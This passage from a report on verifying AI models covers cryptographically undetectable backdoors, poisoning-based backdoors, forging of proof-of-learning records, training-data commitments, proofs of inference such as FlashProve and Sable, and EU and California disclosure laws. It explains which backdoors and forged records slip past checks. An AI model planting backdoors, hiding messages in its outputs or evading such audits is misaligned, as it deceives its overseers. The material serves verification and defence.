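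Their first theorem covers auditors who can only ask the model questions. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption. If it is true, someone can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find from the classifier's answers alone. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

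This holds even if the auditor can also query the original model. Without the key, the auditor cannot find a single input on which the two models give different answers. Reading the weights may reveal that someone has added something, because this kind of backdoor is not designed to be undetectable in the weights, but it does not help the auditor find an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second theorem is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers a kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed while the algorithm trains the rest. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, even an auditor with all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for another kind of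 network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

The second theorem does not cover modern language models, because they have dozens of layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights many times. Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether this kind of backdoor could survive further training. The proofs therefore don't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable to someone with the weights. But if their assumptions hold, no efficient test can be guaranteed to find every possible backdoor in every kind of model.

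With enough labelled examples, a defender can learn what triggers a backdoor that was installed only by poisoning the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who affects training only through the answers attached to the examples, giving bad answers to prompts with the trigger and normal answers to the rest. The model has to learn from these examples which prompts count as triggers, so a defender with just as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

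Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and the defender could reconstruct every backdoor found to work for the attacker. The defender worked out the trigger rule from known examples, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. An auditor who has never seen the trigger has no such examples, and may get them only after someone has used the backdoor.

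## What can records and proofs of training verify that tests on the finished model cannot?

An auditor who can't find a backdoor in a model can still check whether anyone has changed the model since its release by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

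The weights of Gemma-2-9b-it take up about 144 billion bits, and comparing hashes would reveal a change to any one of them. No chemical test is this exact, but a hash doesn't show how much has changed. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash as completely as planting a backdoor does.

A hash doesn't identify who made the file, but the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An impostor then cannot pass off an altered copy as the developer's without stealing the secret key. But the signature is still valid if the developer secretly built the model from a rival's weights, or if the file already contained a backdoor when it was signed. A signed file on a website also doesn't show that the provider's servers are running it.

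Developers can hash their training data too. If a company publishes the hash of its dataset before a dispute, a court can later check whether the company has handed over the same dataset. The company may still have trained on something else, so a verifier needs a record of the training itself to connect the data to the weights.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with the first such scheme, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The scheme was meant to let developers show that they had done the computation needed to train a model, for example in a dispute with someone who had copied the weights.

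During training, the developer regularly saves the current weights as a checkpoint and records the data used between checkpoints. A verifier later picks a few segments, repeats the training from one checkpoint, and checks whether the result matches the next. Someone who stole the model would have only the final weights and would have to invent the earlier checkpoints and data records. Jia and colleagues argued that inventing a convincing record would take as much computation as training the model.

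Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training record with less computation. A forger can choose a supposedly random starting point close to the stolen weights, or design training examples whose updates lead towards them. The verifier has to accept small mismatches because rounding differs slightly each time the training runs. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that nobody can make the scheme provably secure without a better understanding of how deep learning finds its solutions.

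### Committing to the data before training

A developer that wants to hide some of its training data is harder to catch than a thief. It really did train the model, so it has genuine checkpoints and can afford to spend a lot on a false record. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a set of checks for this case:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, then hashes all the resulting codes together with a number of its choice. This gives a seed.
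2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
3. The developer trains on the documents in that order, saves checkpoints, and leaves out the last few documents for comparison.
4. Afterwards, the developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints.

In symbols, the seed is s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r), where H is the hash function, the d's are the documents and r is the developer's number. If the developer later removes a document from the list, the seed and the entire order change, so the checkpoints no longer fit the claimed record. The developer also cannot design examples that steer the weights, because it has to choose the examples before it knows what the weights will be when the model reaches them.

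The same rule makes it harder to hide a parent model. The starting weights must come from the seed, so a company that started from a rival's model would need to fake the early part of its record. A valid record could have largely settled the dispute over Pangu and Qwen.

To check the order, the verifier uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and then partly forgets it. The checkpoints show the model's predictions just before and just after it trained on a text, a comparison that outsiders lack in membership inference. The verifier compares the improvement with that for the documents left out, and can also average over a lot of text. The main experiments used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Each of the 18 segments contained about 490 million tokens, and testing 1% of a segment's tokens was usually enough.

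Choi and colleagues then forged records in several ways:

| Forgery | How the checks detected it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no trace of earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints showed no improvement on the data they had supposedly just used |
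| Claiming data that the model never trained on (5, 50 or 95% of a segment) | Too many of the claimed texts showed no improvement |
| Secretly adding 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | The weights moved unusually far, and repeating the segment gave different weights |

The test for omitted data also gives an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer left out of training. Suppose that 10% of texts outside the training data fall below some level of improvement, but only 3% of the claimed training texts do. At most about 30% of the claimed texts can have been left out, because otherwise more than 3% of them would have fallen below that level.

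Additions are harder to detect than omissions. The verifier cannot test how well the model remembers texts it doesn't know about, so it has to repeat segments of the training, and each of the 18 takes about 5.6% of the original training compute. If the developer added data to nine segments, repeating two at random would have a 76% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer added data to only one, the chance would be 11%. A large addition moves the weights suspiciously far, which helps the verifier choose which segments to repeat. The developer could hide this by skipping an equal amount of declared data, but the test for omissions might then detect the skipped data.

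Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added to a few training segments, so the checks cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights would be a tiny part of any segment. Even if the verifier repeated the segment containing them, the difference would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding errors. The checks can also miss small direct edits to the weights.

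Not counting repeated segments of the training run, the tests add only about 1.3% to its cost. The more serious obstacles are that the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and that the developer has to reveal its data, code and weights, perhaps on a secure computer that both sides trust. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task and nobody can hash that data before it exists.

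Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to reveal the data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that someone carried out LoRA fine-tuning correctly. Producing the proof takes 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it takes less than four seconds. These times appear to be for a single update of the weights, in which case a fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion weights and takes 16 to 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, plus about two minutes per billion weights to commit to the model. Full training runs process trillions of tokens, so proving every step of one is still far from practical.

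### Recomputing the answers

Even a perfect training record doesn't show which model answers customers' questions. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that safety evaluations have the same problem, since their results may not apply to a modified version of the model.

One solution is to let someone who has the approved weights recompute the service's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, which removes most of the randomness that hampers statistical tests.

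Suppose the model gives "cat" a 60% chance and "dog" 40%, so an honest provider has to output "cat" whenever the random number is below 0.6. Rounding on a different chip might change the 60% to 59.9%, but that would change the word only if the random number fell between 0.599 and 0.600, or about once in 1,000 tokens. A 4-bit copy that shifted the probability by three percentage points would produce a different word about once in 33 tokens. Over 300 tokens, the checker would expect about nine mismatches from the 4-bit copy and usually none from an honest provider.

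Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999). Their method requires nothing extra from the provider, but the checker has to run the model. Customers can do this for open models, but for a closed model such as Claude, they would have to rely on the developer or on an auditor with access to the weights.

The provider must not be free to choose the random numbers used in sampling. Some other methods only compare the model's internal activity with that of the checker's copy as both process the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a match shows the text is consistent with the model, but not that normal sampling produced it. Someone who controlled the server could still have picked particular words, perhaps to hide a message.

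### Secure hardware

Some processors and AI chips can produce a signed record of what they run. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The software can also hash the model's weights and include that hash in the record. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the approved software and model, without seeing the weights. Running a large model this way usually slows it by only a few percent.

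Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. In 2025 researchers extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which the provider has because it owns the machine. Attestation therefore protects better against a hacker or a careless employee than against a provider determined to cheat.

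### Proving each answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties the provider to one set of weights, as a hash does. To prove an answer, the provider records the intermediate results of the calculation and turns them into polynomials. A mistake anywhere in the calculation breaks an equation between the polynomials, and the checker tests these equations at random points.

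Checking a few random points is enough because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the checker picks each point at random from about 2¹²⁴, a false equation has less than one chance in 10³¹ of passing.

This used to be much too slow. In late 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* put the time for models the size of Llama 2 at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token, at a cost of about 6 cents.

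In November 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators published FlashProve, a provable inference system for much larger models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that provable inference could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

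| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Work compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times as much | 41 to 50 times as much |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
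| Hides the weights | yes | no |

Sable suits only open models for now, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about the reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof covers only the single most likely token to follow a given passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Unlike Sable, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or whether the provider has cut a reply short.

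Both systems also prove answers from a slightly different model, one that uses only whole numbers to avoid differences in rounding. Sable's version of Qwen picks the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time, and scores 81.8% instead of 83.2% on MMLU, a broad exam. The proofs would apply only if the provider served this version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the substitution by proving that each step of the normal calculation falls within allowed rounding limits. Its proofs hide the weights and take about 10 milliseconds to check.

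A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it. A computer proof checker has verified the mathematical argument behind FlashProve, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked mathematics and the running code all match.

Providers don't need to prove every answer, because an auditor can wait until it has the answers and then demand proofs for 100 chosen at random. If 5% of the answers came from a cheaper model, the sample would almost certainly include one, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. At Sable's cost, the 100 proofs would cost about $6. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also audits a random sample of requests, but requires the provider to prove only how far its answers are from those of the claimed model, which allows for harmless rounding differences.

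Others save time by proving only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models with up to 70 billion weights, divides the calculation into pieces, commits to all of them and proves a random few. In one large run, it proved five of 163 pieces. If the provider had replaced the whole model, checking any one piece would have revealed it. If only one piece had altered weights, the check would have had a 3% chance of including it. An auditor who repeated the check on 100 answers would have a 96% chance of finding the altered piece. However, each answer took about 13.9 hours, almost all of it spent running the model in whole-number form.

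*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further and checks only a path of connected units through the model. For Llama-2-7B, it commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds to prove all of it. But the faster method can easily miss a small change outside the checked path.

### What the law makes developers disclose

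Laws require much less than these methods could provide. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the official template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text collected. Smaller companies can list fewer. Open models are exempt from some of the Act's other paperwork but not from the summary. Models used only for research before release fall outside the Act.

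The European Commission's AI Office can investigate, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But under the Act's preamble, the office should monitor whether developers have met this duty without checking the training data work by work for copyright compliance. A developer that left one pirated library out of its summary could therefore expect no routine check of the summary against its actual data.

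California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the main parts of the required summary:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many data points they contain
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
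- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity, but it makes no general exception for small companies or open models. The summaries can be very broad. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists categories such as public material, data from partners and data from users, and says the company began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator might learn from such a summary where to look next, but not whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

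AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and doesn't require an independent check. California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices, and the state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance.

xAI is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and would reveal trade secrets that could help its competitors. California replies that it asks only for high-level facts about a product, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state calls this transparency an important governmental interest. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law temporarily. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to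 demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

### Which false records would pass?

The table compares how the methods would handle six false claims. The training record is the kind Choi and colleagues propose, and the proof of an answer covers the whole calculation.

| False claim | Signed hash | Training record | Proof of each answer | Public summary |
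|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approved weights are unchanged, but someone edited them after approval | exposes it | exposes it if the verifier compares the final weights | exposes it | accepts it |
| The provider is serving the published model, but it runs a 4-bit copy | accepts it | accepts it | exposes it | accepts it |
| The developer trained from scratch, but it started from a rival's weights | accepts it | probably exposes it | accepts it | accepts it |
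| The data list is complete, but it omits a large library of books | accepts it | probably exposes it | accepts it | accepts it unless someone investigates |
| The data list is complete, but it omits 250 poisoned documents | accepts it | probably accepts it | accepts it | accepts it |
| The developer wrote its own synthetic data, but it copied a rival's answers | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it |

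The developer can pass every check on the last claim by hashing the copied answers and training on them in the right order, because the record accurately describes the text and is false only about its origin. If the rival had watermarked its answers, a verifier with the dataset could search for the watermark directly, which is much easier than finding traces of it in the finished model. Otherwise, an investigator would need the rival's account logs or the developer's purchase records, much as a honey inspector needs a packer's invoices.
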